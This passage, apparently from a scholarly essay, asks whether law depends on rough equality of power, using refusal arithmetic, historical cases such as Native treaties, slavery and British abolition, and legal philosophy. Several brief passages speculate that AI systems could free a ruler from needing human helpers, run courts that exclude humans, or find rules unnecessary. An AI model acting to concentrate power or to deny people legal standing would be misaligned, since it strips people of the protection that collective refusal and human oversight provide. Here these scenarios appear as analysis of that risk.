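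Ellickson proposed that close-knit groups develop norms that serve the overall welfare of their members. A group is close-knit, in his sense, when information about people's conduct circulates easily and informal power is widely spread, so that members can punish one another. This supports the idea that rules tend to serve those who can enforce them. The ranchers he studied could also turn to courts and a sheriff, so their case doesn't show what norms could achieve alone. Norms that serve a group's overall welfare may still be hard on a few of its members, or on outsiders. Nineteenth-century whalers, whom Ellickson also studied, had effective customs for deciding who owned a harpooned whale but none that limited how many whales they killed.

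### How many people must refuse

The balance of power between a ruler and everyone else depends on how many helpers he needs. If n people are available for a task and m of them are enough, the task fails only when at least n − m + 1 refuse.

Suppose a ruler orders the seizure of a minority's farms. He needs soldiers to evict the owners, clerks to find the farms in the land register, and taxpayers to fund the operation. The order fails if he runs short of any of these. The table shows how many refusals it takes to stop him before and after he acquires better weapons, a computerised register and enough oil revenue to do without taxes.

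| Helpers | Available | Needed before | Refusals that stop the order | Needed after | Refusals that stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 600 | 401 | 100 | 901 |
| Clerks | 100 | 80 | 21 | 10 | 91 |
| Taxpayers | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,001 | 0 | No number is enough |

At first, 21 clerks can save the farms by refusing to help. Afterwards, 91 clerks or 901 soldiers must refuse, and the taxpayers can do nothing. If AI systems did all the work of the clerks and soldiers, it would not be enough for every clerk and soldier to refuse. Hiring replacements also raises the number who must refuse. A ruler who still needs 600 soldiers but can hire 300 foreigners will fail only if 701 soldiers refuse.

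A modest fall in the number of helpers a ruler needs can make his orders very unlikely to fail. Suppose he has ten officers, each with a 30 per cent chance of refusing an order, whatever the others do. If he needs eight of them, the order fails about 62 per cent of the time. If he needs only three, it fails less than once in 600 times, even though each officer is as likely to refuse as before.

Needing fewer people also changes what a ruler does for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that leaders who depend on a large coalition concentrate on effective public policy, while those who depend on a small one provide private benefits to its members. Suppose a ruler can spend 1,000 points on courts and roads worth 5 points to every citizen, or divide the points among the supporters he needs. If he needs ten,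 each would get 100 points and prefer the payment. If he needs 500, each would get only 2 points and prefer the courts and roads. The two options are equal at 200 supporters, when each share is 5 points. A ruler who needs few helpers therefore has less reason to provide courts for everyone, and his helpers have less reason to demand them.

Supporting a regime does not by itself secure a group's interests. In Weingast's *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* (1994), a regime attends closely to groups it cannot survive without and can ignore supporters it doesn't need. A group that provides the last bit of support the regime needs can bargain hard, unless another group could replace it. Opponents, whose support the regime doesn't need, usually pay for the benefits that others receive.

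### Oppressive coalitions and frightened ones

Coalitions that restrain a ruler can also oppress the people they leave out, as Hart's dominant groups do. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that by about 1800 democracy in the United States was self-enforcing except for the issue of slavery. They add that when it became self-enforcing again after the Civil War, it was democracy "for white males".

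The usual remedy for oppression by a majority is a rule that lets a minority block the majority's decisions. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) connect such rules with constitutional stability in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*. But a veto protects only the minority that holds it. Before the Civil War, American politicians kept a balance between slave and free states, which gave the South a veto in the Senate. Weingast explains in *American Civil War Project* that most Northerners avoided attacking slavery while this balance lasted, because such attacks could not succeed. The arrangement reassured slaveholders and kept the peace for decades, but it harmed enslaved people, who had no part in it.

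Coalitions may also fail to form even when nearly everyone wants the ruler gone. Suppose an officer would gain 2 points if he joined a mutiny that succeeded and lose 10 if he joined one that failed. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is more than 83 per cent. If the ruler raises the penalty to 38 points, the officer needs to be 95 per cent sure. Surveillance makes such confidence hard to reach, because officers cannot safely ask one another what they would do. A ruler may then survive because officers guess wrongly about one another, a possibility Hume's argument allows.

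Small changes in the danger of revolting can have large effects. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr 2024), a study of constraints on rulers in the Islamic political tradition, uses a model in which citizens face nearly the same danger if they revolt. Almost all of them revolt if that danger is below a certain threshold, and almost none do if it is above. A slightly harsher punishment can therefore end almost all resistance, and a slightly milder one can bring down a government that seemed secure.

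### The condition that replaces individual equality

These arguments replace rough equality between individuals with two conditions. The strongest party must need the cooperation of many people, and those people must be able to withhold it together. The resulting law will protect the people whose refusal matters and anyone else for whom they are willing to refuse, as the clerks might for the farmers.

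The number of soldiers a ruler needs depends on weapons and organisation, which exist independently of the law. But people's ability to refuse together to obey depends partly on constitutions, courts and public rules, so law helps to preserve the balance of power that supports it. A working legal order is therefore sturdier than a comparison of individual strength would suggest, and harder to rebuild once people stop expecting one another to defend it.

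It also means that law can lose its support without any change in the people it governs. When the ruler in the example needs 100 soldiers instead of 600, his subjects are no weaker and no less willing to resist, and the strongest of them must still sleep. But 401 soldiers who could once have stopped him no longer can.

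## Law among unequals in history

Most past legal orders governed people of very unequal power, so we can test three versions of the equality thesis against history. The origin version predicts that lasting law begins among parties who can hurt one another, not where one side has simply conquered the other. The stability version predicts that law decays once some people are strong enough to do without the rest. The scope version, as amended for the hens, predicts that people who cannot resist get protection only if someone powerful chooses to defend them.

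This last prediction is almost impossible to refute, because whenever a weak group gains protection, somebody with power must have granted it. A harder test is to ask why they granted it. The equality thesis can explain defenders who acted under pressure or stood to gain, but not those who acted from conviction and against their own interests.

Every emperor and slave owner had to sleep and relied on helpers, so none of them resembled Hart's giants. We can therefore learn from history what happens to law when one group is far stronger than another, but not what would happen if one party needed nobody.

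### From buying land to taking it

Some of the best evidence for the thesis comes from North America, where settlers first bought most of the land they wanted and later took much of it by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why two sides that both preferred a settlement to a war came to fight more often. The American Conservative summarises their answer as the relative cost of fighting and bargaining. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, so disputes turn violent more often. Bargaining costs less when, for example, other tribes recognise who owns the land.

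According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles against them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. The United States ratified about 368 treaties between 1778 and 1868, or about four a year, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Access Genealogy lists 1,065 actions between regular troops and Native Americans from 1866 to 1891, or about 41 a year, though many of these may have been skirmishes.

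Early leaders bought Native land because war was expensive. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, notes that King Philip's War in the 1670s damaged or destroyed over half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that it could buy Native land for less than it would cost to take it. Anderson and McChesney thought this changed with the standing army, which dates from the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. With a standing army, taxpayers elsewhere bore much of the cost. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes the argument that the army also created professional soldiers who could gain from a war even if the population as a whole lost by it.

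The army can't be the whole explanation, because civilians could be violent without regular troops. California offered bounties for scalps in 1859, and Minnesota did in 1863. Easier use of force is also not enough to explain war, because Fearon's result implies that a side facing near-certain defeat should accept worse terms instead of fighting.

Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used software to compare the language of about 600 treaties and similar agreements made between 1784 and 1911, and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles. This fits the contest model, which predicts that the weaker side's share shrinks well before its protection disappears. In 1871 Congress ended formal treaty-making and gave the House of Representatives more say in dealings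 with Native nations, but Spirling found little sign that this changed the terms. He concluded that institutional details make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy, because American negotiators mixed purchase with bluff, fraud and threats. The Supreme Court helped them in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) by holding that only the federal government could acquire land from Native nations, which kept prices low by preventing settlers from bidding against one another. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models the process in four steps. Settlers choose how much violence to use, the Native nation chooses how strongly to resist, the settlers make an offer, and the nation accepts it or goes to war. Violence in the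 first step lowers the price settlers offer in the third. If activists make resistance easier, settlers use less violence and pay more.

A court ruling in favour of the weaker side did little to help the Cherokee. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the ruling. Three years later a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land. The Cherokee Nation called the treaty invalid, but the army then marched the Cherokee west to what is now Oklahoma.

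The American record therefore supports the idea that agreements between peoples last only while each has something to fear or gain from the other. Economic interests mattered as well as strength. Kades suggests that the French had more peaceful relations with Native nations than the British did because the French fur trade relied on Native trappers, whereas British farmers wanted the land itself. We can't use this record to separate the effect of force becoming easier to use from the effects of disease, railways and a fast-growing settler population, which were weakening Native nations at the same time. For most of the period the two sides shared no legal order, so the evidence concerns treaties more than law within a society.

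### Armed miners and rival nobles

Evidence for the origin version comes from the California gold rush, which began in 1848. Thousands of armed men were digging for gold far from any officials. The economist John Umbeck, whose work Kades describes, predicted that because guns made the miners about equally dangerous, their rules would give them plots of about equal value. He found that they did, and that violence was rare. Miners defended the claim of anyone who kept the rules, and treated a rule-breaker's claim as open to whoever wanted it.

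Most of the miners had grown up with courts and private property, so they did not invent law from nothing. Their rules also did not benefit everyone in California. In 1851 federal negotiators signed eighteen treaties that would have left Native nations in the state with about 8.5 million acres. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without payment. One of California's senators said miners would invade any reservation with gold in it and the whole army could not drive them out. The scope version predicts this contrast between armed miners, who could enforce a claim, and Native Californians, who could not.

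Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) that most states in recorded history have been coalitions of powerful people, many with armed followers. These rivals keep the peace because each has land, offices or monopolies that he would lose in a war. At first their privileges are personal, so a lord holds land because he is the king's ally and may lose it when the king dies. Law becomes impersonal when members of the elite find it useful to all hold the same rights, whoever they are.

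North, Wallis and Weingast's main example is English land. After 1066, William the Conqueror gave estates to his followers in return for service. Over the next six centuries, courts and Parliament turned such grants into property that an owner could sell or leave by will. Most of the population gained little at first. North and his coauthors think elites in Britain, France and the United States opened these rights to other citizens mainly in the nineteenth century, when the elites saw advantages in doing so.

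This account supports a modified origin version, in which the rough equality is among armed coalitions instead of individuals. It fits the stability version less well. In this account, one condition for extending rights to everyone is that the state brings all military force under political control, so the nobles had given up their private armies by the time law was strongest. Something other than the old balance of arms must have kept the law in place, most likely elections, courts and the state's need for taxpayers.

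### Slaves, wives and subjects

Slavery is the most obvious difficulty for the thesis, because Roman and American slave law both lasted for centuries. Roman law treated slaves as property, but a master could let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*. The slave could trade with this money, and people who dealt with him could sue the master for debts up to the fund's value. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, observes that the slave could therefore act as more than an agent without being a legal person. Some slaves used the money to buy their freedom. But the master owned the fund and could take it back, so the rules protected creditors and made slaves more profitable without giving the slaves a right to anything.

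The Romans knew that a slave could kill his master, and they used law to reduce the danger. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the official in charge of the city of Rome. By ancient custom, every slave living under the same roof had to die. The historian Tacitus reports that there were 400, and that the emperor Nero lined the streets with soldiers because a crowd was trying to stop the executions. The rule gave each slave a strong reason to inform on the others. Masters and slaves were vulnerable to each other, but this led to terror instead of compromise because the masters could act together and the slaves could not.

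A century later, the emperor Antoninus Pius ordered intolerably cruel owners to sell the slaves they mistreated. He said this was in the interest of masters themselves, which is the kind of reason one would expect on the equality thesis.

American slave codes offered less protection. Under a Virginia statute of 1669, an owner who killed a slave while punishing him committed no felony, on the grounds that nobody would deliberately destroy his own property. In *State v. Mann* (1829), a North Carolina court overturned the conviction of a man who had shot an enslaved woman, Lydia, as she ran from a beating. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute".

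These codes were public, officials applied them, and most people obeyed them, many out of fear. They were legal orders, so law does not require rough equality between all the groups it governs. The thesis still holds, as Hart's account would suggest, among members of the dominant group. Owners needed other white people to catch runaways and serve on patrols, and they treated those people as holders of rights.

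Marriage was a milder but even more common form of legal inequality. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's, and he controlled most of her property and any wages she earned. Chesterman quotes the summary that husband and wife were one person, "and the husband is that person". Coverture lasted from the Middle Ages into the nineteenth century, even though wives were numerous and their husbands lived with them and depended on them every day.

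Some medieval serfs gained when their labour became more valuable. English villeins, or unfree tenants, could not sue their lord over land in the king's courts, though manor courts gave them some protection under local custom. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed at least a third of the population. Lords then had to compete for workers, and villeinage gradually disappeared despite laws against higher wages. Yet lords in much of eastern Europe responded to a shortage of labour by tightening serfdom. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants did better because their villages were more used to organising against landlords. As in Weingast's model, people's ability to act together mattered more than how valuable each of them was.

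Empires provide the clearest evidence against the origin version. British officials wrote the Indian Penal Code, which took effect in 1862 among conquered people who had no vote. India kept the code when the British left in 1947 and replaced it only in 2024.

The British could not have run India without Indian soldiers, police and clerks, but this dependence did not produce equality before the law. In 1883 the government proposed to let Indian judges try Europeans in country districts. British residents protested so fiercely that the government gave accused Europeans the right to a jury that was at least half European or American.

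### Rulers caught by their own law

Laws that the strong make for their own benefit may still restrain them. The English historian E. P. Thompson argued this in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), a study of the Black Act of 1723. As Cole explains in *An Unqualified Human Good* (2001), landowners and officials were taking over forests and commons where poorer people had long grazed animals and cut turf. Some of those people blackened their faces and raided the deer parks. Parliament responded with the death penalty for deer stealing, tree cutting and similar offences. Thompson, a Marxist, called the act "a bad law, drawn by bad legislators".

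E. P. Thompson argued that law can make a ruling class's power look legitimate only if it seems just, and that it can't seem just for long unless it sometimes is. Rulers who justify their power by appealing to law therefore become "prisoners of their own rhetoric". His readers had expected him to conclude instead that law is simply a weapon of the ruling class.

Thompson had several kinds of evidence. Tenants who could afford a lawyer occasionally defeated landowners by citing sixteenth-century precedents. A publican in Richmond escaped a death sentence even though the king, the first minister and the government's lawyers had already decided on it. When radicals inspired by Thomas Paine challenged the constitution at the end of the century, the governing class had to choose between ruling by force and obeying its own rules, and Thompson thought it chose the rules. In 1794, for example, juries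 acquitted three leading radicals of treason, and the government let them go.

Other writers on the left were dismayed, especially when Thompson called the rule of law "an unqualified human good". The legal historian Morton Horwitz objected in a 1977 review that the rule of law also prevents the benevolent use of power, and that formal equality helps to hide real inequality. The historian Perry Anderson pointed out in 1980 that a tyrant can govern by law too. Cole thinks such critics misunderstood Thompson, who meant only to distinguish rulers bound by legal rules from rulers with unlimited discretion, whatever the source or content of the rules.

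The historical evidence is weaker than the argument, because most of the foresters lost and a handful of acquittals does not show how often the law protected the poor. Thompson's explanation is also closer to the equality thesis than it looks. Eighteenth-century England had no professional police force, and its rulers relied on unpaid constables and on jurors who could refuse to convict. The rulers needed the law to look fair to secure these people's cooperation, much as Hume's sultan needed his mamelukes' good opinion.

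Thompson also thought that England's rulers submitted to the law partly because they could not bear to "shatter their own self-image" after 150 years of constitutional government. This explanation would be a bigger problem for the thesis, because a ruler with that motive might obey the law even if he needed nobody's help. But the rulers of eighteenth-century England did need help, so their case can't show how strong the motive is by itself.

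### Protection for people who could not force it

Enslaved people in the Caribbean could not vote and lived thousands of miles from Parliament, yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire. Historians have attributed these laws to pressure, interest and conviction.

Enslaved people certainly exerted pressure. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and had founded Haiti by 1804. Tens of thousands rose in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and the authorities executed more than 300 of them. Parliament passed the abolition act less than two years later.

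But in Virginia, revolt led to harsher laws. In August 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt there that killed more than fifty white people. The state legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it, and then banned Black people from preaching. Slaveholders had great influence over that legislature, whereas most members of the British Parliament owned no slaves, and more than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833. Revolts made slavery more expensive and frightening to maintain, but those in power still chose whether to respond with freedom or harsher laws.

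Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it had become less useful to British capitalists. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still a valuable and growing part of British trade when Parliament abolished the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year. If Drescher, Kaufmann and Pape are even roughly right, self-interest can't explain what Britain did, and conviction must be a large part of the explanation.

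Even so, those in power did not treat enslaved people as parties to a settlement. The British government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the enslaved people nothing. Moral conviction helped end slavery, but it did not make the powerful people who had profited from it bear the full cost.

Interest explains more of the reform of coverture. An entirely male Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and their property in 1882, decades before women could vote in parliamentary elections. Women had campaigned for the change but could not compel it. But many men had daughters, and rich fathers had long used trusts to keep a daughter's money from her husband. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt argued in 2009 that men wanted power over their own wives but rights for their daughters, and that their concern for their daughters grew as education became more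 valuable. Some reformers, such as John Stuart Mill, also believed that coverture was wrong.

The amended scope version is consistent with both cases, but British abolition is a serious problem for the view that the powerful defend the weak only for their own benefit.

### Why weak states keep their borders

States differ in power far more than individuals do, and Hart thought this helped explain why international law lacks organised sanctions. Trying to punish a great power, like trying to punish one of the giants he imagined, might fail or do more harm than the offence. Hart still thought international rules were binding, because governments base claims on them, criticise those who break them, and rarely admit to ignoring them.

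For centuries, strong states often absorbed weak ones, as one would expect if law depended simply on equality of power. But the political scientist Mark Zacher found in 2001 that while roughly four in five wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 ended with some of it changing hands, fewer than one in three did between 1946 and 2000. Costa Rica has kept its borders despite abolishing its army in 1948.

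Coalitions are part of the explanation. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and an alliance led by the United States drove it out the next year. Many weak states also benefit from a common rule. In 1964 most African governments agreed to keep the borders they had inherited from colonial rule, because almost any of them could have faced a claim from a neighbour or a breakaway region. Somalia objected because it wanted land from its neighbours. Conquest may also be less profitable than it used to be, since a conqueror can exploit a mine more easily than the skills of a population determined to resist.

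These causes are hard to tell apart because they all date from the same few decades, which were also the first decades of nuclear weapons. The change is also less complete than it appears from Zacher's figures. Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but states still often seized small pieces of territory, hoping to avoid a war. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Other countries sent Ukraine weapons, but none sent an army to fight Russia, a nuclear power. This is the difficulty Hart described, and it means weak states are safest when the country threatening them is not one of the strongest.

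### The cases compared

| Case | What the thesis predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Native nations | Stability: agreements fail as one side grows stronger | Terms worsened from the 1820s, and seizure later replaced treaties |
| California gold rush | Origin: rules begin among equally dangerous people | Armed miners shared out claims about equally |
| Native Californians | Scope: people who cannot resist go unprotected | They lost their land without payment |
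| Roman and American slavery | Stability: law does not last between very unequal groups | It lasted for centuries, but mainly served the dominant group |
| Indian Penal Code | Origin: lasting law does not begin in conquest | The code outlived the empire by 77 years |
| England under the Black Act | Stability: rulers obey the law only if others can make them | Poor defendants sometimes won, but rulers needed jurors and constables |
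| British abolition | Scope: the strong protect the weak only under pressure or for gain | Both played a part, but conviction seems necessary too |
| Married women's property | Scope: the same | Fathers' interests explain much of the reform |
| Weak states since 1945 | Stability: strong states absorb weak ones | Most kept their borders, often with help from other states |

Scholars chose these cases because the cases seemed to support or contradict a theory, so we can't infer from the number of rows on each side how often unequal societies keep their law. Legal orders that lasted are also more likely to have left records than those that collapsed. A single counterexample can refute some versions of the thesis despite these biases, but a fair test of the weaker claim that equality makes law more likely would have to include the societies whose law failed.

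## Shared moral understanding and shared limits

Everyone in those historical cases, emperor or slave, could understand a rule and tell when someone had broken it. The cases therefore can't test the other half of the equality thesis, that law depends on moral understanding.

Some writers trace law to shared weaknesses instead. People know too little, favour themselves, and struggle to act together in large numbers, and rules help them cope. A highly capable AI system might understand human rules perfectly but lack these weaknesses, and so have little use for the rules.

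### Duties between people who could change places

Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, distinguished the duties that any ordered society needs, such as not killing, from the higher standards that people can only aspire to. HackMD's *The Morality of Law* quotes the comparison he took from Adam Smith: duties are like rules of grammar, which people need in order to communicate at all, and aspirations are like critics' advice on writing beautifully. Fuller thought that duties generally grow out of some exchange. He named three conditions under which a person most easily understands and accepts a duty:

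- Voluntary agreement: the parties create the duty themselves.
- Equal value: what each does for the other is in some sense worth the same.
- Reversible roles: the duty you owe me today is one I may owe you tomorrow.

A baker who buys flour on credit has a duty of this kind. She chose the deal, the flour is worth about what she will pay, and next month the miller may owe her for bread. Fuller concluded that traders in a market meet the conditions best. He pointed out that Friedrich Hayek, who defended free markets, and the Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis, who wanted to end them, both tied law to market exchange. Pashukanis expected law to disappear along with the market.

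Fuller was describing where duty works best, so a duty can survive when one of the conditions fails. People must obey criminal laws they never agreed to, and a father must feed his baby even though he gets nothing of equal value in return. But if roles can never be reversed, people lose a common reason for fairness. A man who may one day face a false accusation has a selfish reason to want fair trials. Fuller repeated Rousseau's question: why should I act as if I were someone else when I am sure I will never be in his position? The white officials who gave literacy tests to Black voters in the Jim Crow South were sure they would never be in those voters' position. An AI system that could not fall ill, grow old or go to prison would be just as sure that it would never face many of the situations human law deals with.

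Fuller also described an exchange in which the roles stay fixed, as they do between a government and its taxpayers. The government announces its rules and promises to judge people only by those rules, and citizens obey in return. This exchange can replace reversible roles only while the government wants its citizens' willing obedience, so it also depends on how much a ruler needs other people.

Fuller acknowledged that the morality of duty cannot settle who belongs to the community whose members owe one another duties. He turned to the morality of aspiration to argue for including everyone of good will. But he also held that the law cannot compel anyone to live up to an aspiration. If a far stronger party admitted humans to its moral community out of aspiration, it would deserve praise, but humans could not have required it to do so.

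### Who has to hold the internal point of view

Fuller was concerned with why people accept duties, and Hart with what accepting a rule consists of. Knowlton, in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, explains Hart's answer using Hart's example of a traffic light. An observer who knew nothing about traffic law could record that cars nearly always stop at red and that other people react angrily when one doesn't. He could then predict drivers' behaviour, but he would miss that they treat the red light as a reason to stop. Hart said that drivers take the internal point of view, meaning that they use the rule as a standard for judging conduct and criticise anyone who breaks it, including themselves.

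People can hold this attitude without morally approving of the legal system. Hart thought they might accept it out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, habit, or a wish to do as others do. Immanuel Kant made a similar point in 1795, when he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they had understanding.

Hart also thought a legal order requires only officials to take the internal point of view, towards the rules for recognising, changing and applying law. Private citizens need only generally obey the rules that govern their conduct, although Knowlton writes that they must generally accept them. Hart conceded that a society in which only officials had the internal point of view "might be deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he thought it would still have a legal system.

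The American legal philosopher Gerald Postema asks more of ordinary people than Hart does. In an interview for the HAPL podcast's *Threats and challenges to the Rule of Law*, he says that every member of a community shares responsibility for holding the others, and its officials, to the law. He calls this fidelity. In his view, an official who breaks the law threatens the rule of law only if lawyers, judges and the public fail to respond. The two views are compatible, because Hart's minimum is for a legal order and Postema's is for the rule of law. Sheeplike citizens can live under a legal order, but they are unlikely to make a powerful ruler obey the law.

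If officials must hold the internal point of view, an AI system that replaced them would have to hold it too. Knowlton argues that computerised officials could not, because a machine cannot reflect on why its decision was wrong. That premise is out of date, since AI systems now routinely check their own work, explain their mistakes and correct them. It is still unclear whether such a system treats a rule as a reason or only behaves as if it did, but Hart also looked for the internal point of view in behaviour such as criticism and demands for conformity.

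In *Law Without Mind*, Davis (2018) imagines a program called Hercules that forecasts court rulings better than any lawyer. A carmaker that only wanted to avoid being sued could rely on the forecasts, but they would not be enough for one that looked to the law for guidance about what its cars ought to do. That carmaker would also have to choose between possible readings of the law, which Davis thinks takes moral judgement. He allows that a program might one day be able to make such judgements. Some researchers now hope to train AI systems to take the internal point of view.

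### A minimum that earns nothing extra

Moral understanding comes in degrees, so an AI system might have much more of it than people do. In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explained why such differences need not matter. He held that people are entitled to equal justice if they can form a conception of their own good and have the capacity for a sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. They need this capacity only to a minimum degree.

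Rawls compared having the capacity for a sense of justice to being inside a circle. A point near the edge is inside just as much as a point near the center. Similarly, an unusually fine sense of justice is a talent like any other. It might help someone become a judge, but it does not give her more basic rights than the people she tries.

On this account, law requires everyone to meet a threshold of understanding, not to have roughly equal understanding. People who meet the threshold still meet it when someone far more capable arrives. Rawls also saw reciprocity in this, because the same capacity entitles people to justice and enables them to give it. Humans could give justice to an AI system of any ability by keeping their promises to it and hearing its complaints fairly.

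The philosopher Peter Singer objected in *Practical Ethics* that Rawls gives no good reason for setting only one threshold for equal status. If a sense of justice matters so much, Singer argued, a society might give higher status to people whose sense of justice is more refined. Ian Carter replied in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that respecting people means declining to examine and grade their capacities once they have passed the minimum. This is a good rule for human officials, who grade badly and have an interest in the result. It may be less convincing to a being that could measure these capacities accurately and would score far above everyone else.

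### Rights without duties

A newborn baby can inherit money, and an adult can sue on her behalf if a hospital injures her. She has no duties, and in England and Wales she cannot be guilty of a crime until she is ten. Rawls thought babies are owed justice because they have the capacity for a sense of justice, even though it has not developed. Fuller's idea of reversible roles also covers babies over a lifetime, since every adult was once a baby and most babies will later care for someone else.

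Neither argument covers Sesha Kittay, who will never acquire the understanding that Rawls described. Rawls claimed only that the capacity for it is sufficient for equal justice, and left open whether it is necessary.

Modern law does not require people to share a moral understanding in order to be protected. The 2006 United Nations convention on disability rights provides that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Courts do consider moral understanding when they decide whom to punish. A defendant too mentally ill to know his act was wrong may have a defence of insanity, but killing him would still be murder.

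A New York appeals court treated the two questions as one in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery* (2014). The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, had sought a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention, to free Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him in a cage. The court refused. It reasoned that rights have historically gone together with duties, and that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do.

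Infants can't bear duties either, yet they are persons in law. The court anticipated this objection in a footnote, which conceded that some humans are less able to bear duties than others but said that human beings have this ability "collectively". This changes the test, because Tommy is denied personhood for his own inability while a baby qualifies through the abilities of other humans. In 2018 Eugene Fahey, a judge on the state's highest court, pointed out that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or a comatose adult, but he agreed that the court should not hear a further appeal. In 2022 the same court rejected a petition for an elephant called Happy by five votes to two, and the majority also relied on animals' inability to bear duties.

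The court's footnote is closer to how the law works than its main argument. Chesterman writes that most legal systems recognise natural persons simply because they are human. They also recognise companies, and some recognise temples, as in India, or a river, as in New Zealand. A river understands nothing, so people have to speak and act for it. Law can therefore protect any number of beings that lack moral understanding, as long as enough others have it to run the courts and represent them. The judges in Tommy's case noted that legislators were free to protect animals by statute, as European legislators had done for hens.

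A rule based on species suits humans because humans wrote it. If AI systems ran the courts and reasoned as the *Lavery* court did, they could exclude humans by basing the rule on what beings like themselves can collectively do. Chesterman suggests that the question may eventually be "whether they will recognize us".

### Rules as a remedy for human limits

Someone can understand a rule without needing it. In paragraph 23 of the section where he discussed the helpless creatures, Hume imagined someone who could reason but knew nothing about human nature, trying to design the best rules of property. The most obvious idea would be to give the most property to the most virtuous, so that those who wanted to do good had the means. Hume thought this might work well in a perfect theocracy, where an infinitely intelligent being "governs by particular volitions", deciding each case separately instead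 of applying general rules.

Hume thought that distributing property by merit would be disastrous among humans. Merit is hard to see, and everyone overrates their own, so people would never agree on who deserved what. He had in mind religious fanatics of the English civil wars who believed that only saints should inherit the earth, and he approved of magistrates who treated them like common robbers. Humans therefore need cruder rules that anyone can apply, such as letting people keep what they make, even if they are scoundrels.

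Hume's argument suggests that a being without human limits could govern without law. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao (2024) applied a similar thought to AI in a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, and Routledge later listed a chapter by him with the same title in a book on AI and law. The lecture's abstract (University of Oxford, 2024) bases the value of law on three facts about people: they can remember and process only so much information, they are prone to bias and favouritism, and they find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. General rules help them work around these limits. Advanced AI systems do not share these limits to the same extent, so they have less reason to value the rule of law, and people who use such systems may need it less too.

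Suppose a town gets 1,000 applications for food stalls and bans any stall within 50 metres of a school. The ban leads to the wrong decision in 100 cases, such as a stall that would open only at weekends. An official who judged each application individually would avoid those errors but would get 150 other cases wrong, either by mistake or to please friends, so the town does better with the rule. If an AI system could judge each case and make only 20 errors, the town would do better without the rule.

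Another advantage of the rule is that people can read it before they spend money on a stall. But an AI system might be able to tell each applicant the answer in advance. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expected technology to replace many general laws with precise instructions for particular people at particular moments, such as a speed limit that changes with the driver and the weather.

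Chiao's argument is independent of the argument from power. A weak AI system with perfect judgement would have less use for general rules, and a tyrant with poor judgement might need them badly. The argument also qualifies one of Hart's truisms, that people have limited understanding and strength of will, since this may not hold for every party that law has to deal with. But it removes only one reason for having rules. Better judgement doesn't make two parties want the same thing, and Hume's point about self-conceit would still apply if each party had an AI system arguing for that party's side.

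### Why angels would need law

In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, Pagallo reverses Kant's remark about devils, arguing that even perfectly moral agents, such as a group of "angelic robots", would need rules to cooperate. These would include what Hart called secondary rules, which allow people to make, change and abolish the rules that govern conduct.

Pagallo argues in part that no moral theory settles what the law should be. A robot that judged actions only by their results would be a poor guide in areas such as fraud, where the law considers intentions. A robot whose intentions were always pure might still injure someone, and many legal systems would make its owner pay even if nobody was at fault. A society has to decide who bears such losses, and perfect virtue does not determine the answer. Most of Pagallo's examples, however, concern robots living among humans, so they are better evidence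 that human law needs rules about robots than that angels would need law among themselves.

A simpler argument is that even angels would need rules to coordinate. Two angels driving towards each other both want to avoid a crash, but being good does not help them choose between left and right. If each picks a side at random, they choose incompatible sides half the time. If they guess on ten such matters, they will agree on all ten less than once in a thousand times. Two angels can avoid this by talking, but millions who have never met need a public rule and a way to change it. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right at five o'clock one morning in September 1967, which was safe only because everyone accepted the same authority's decision about when to switch.

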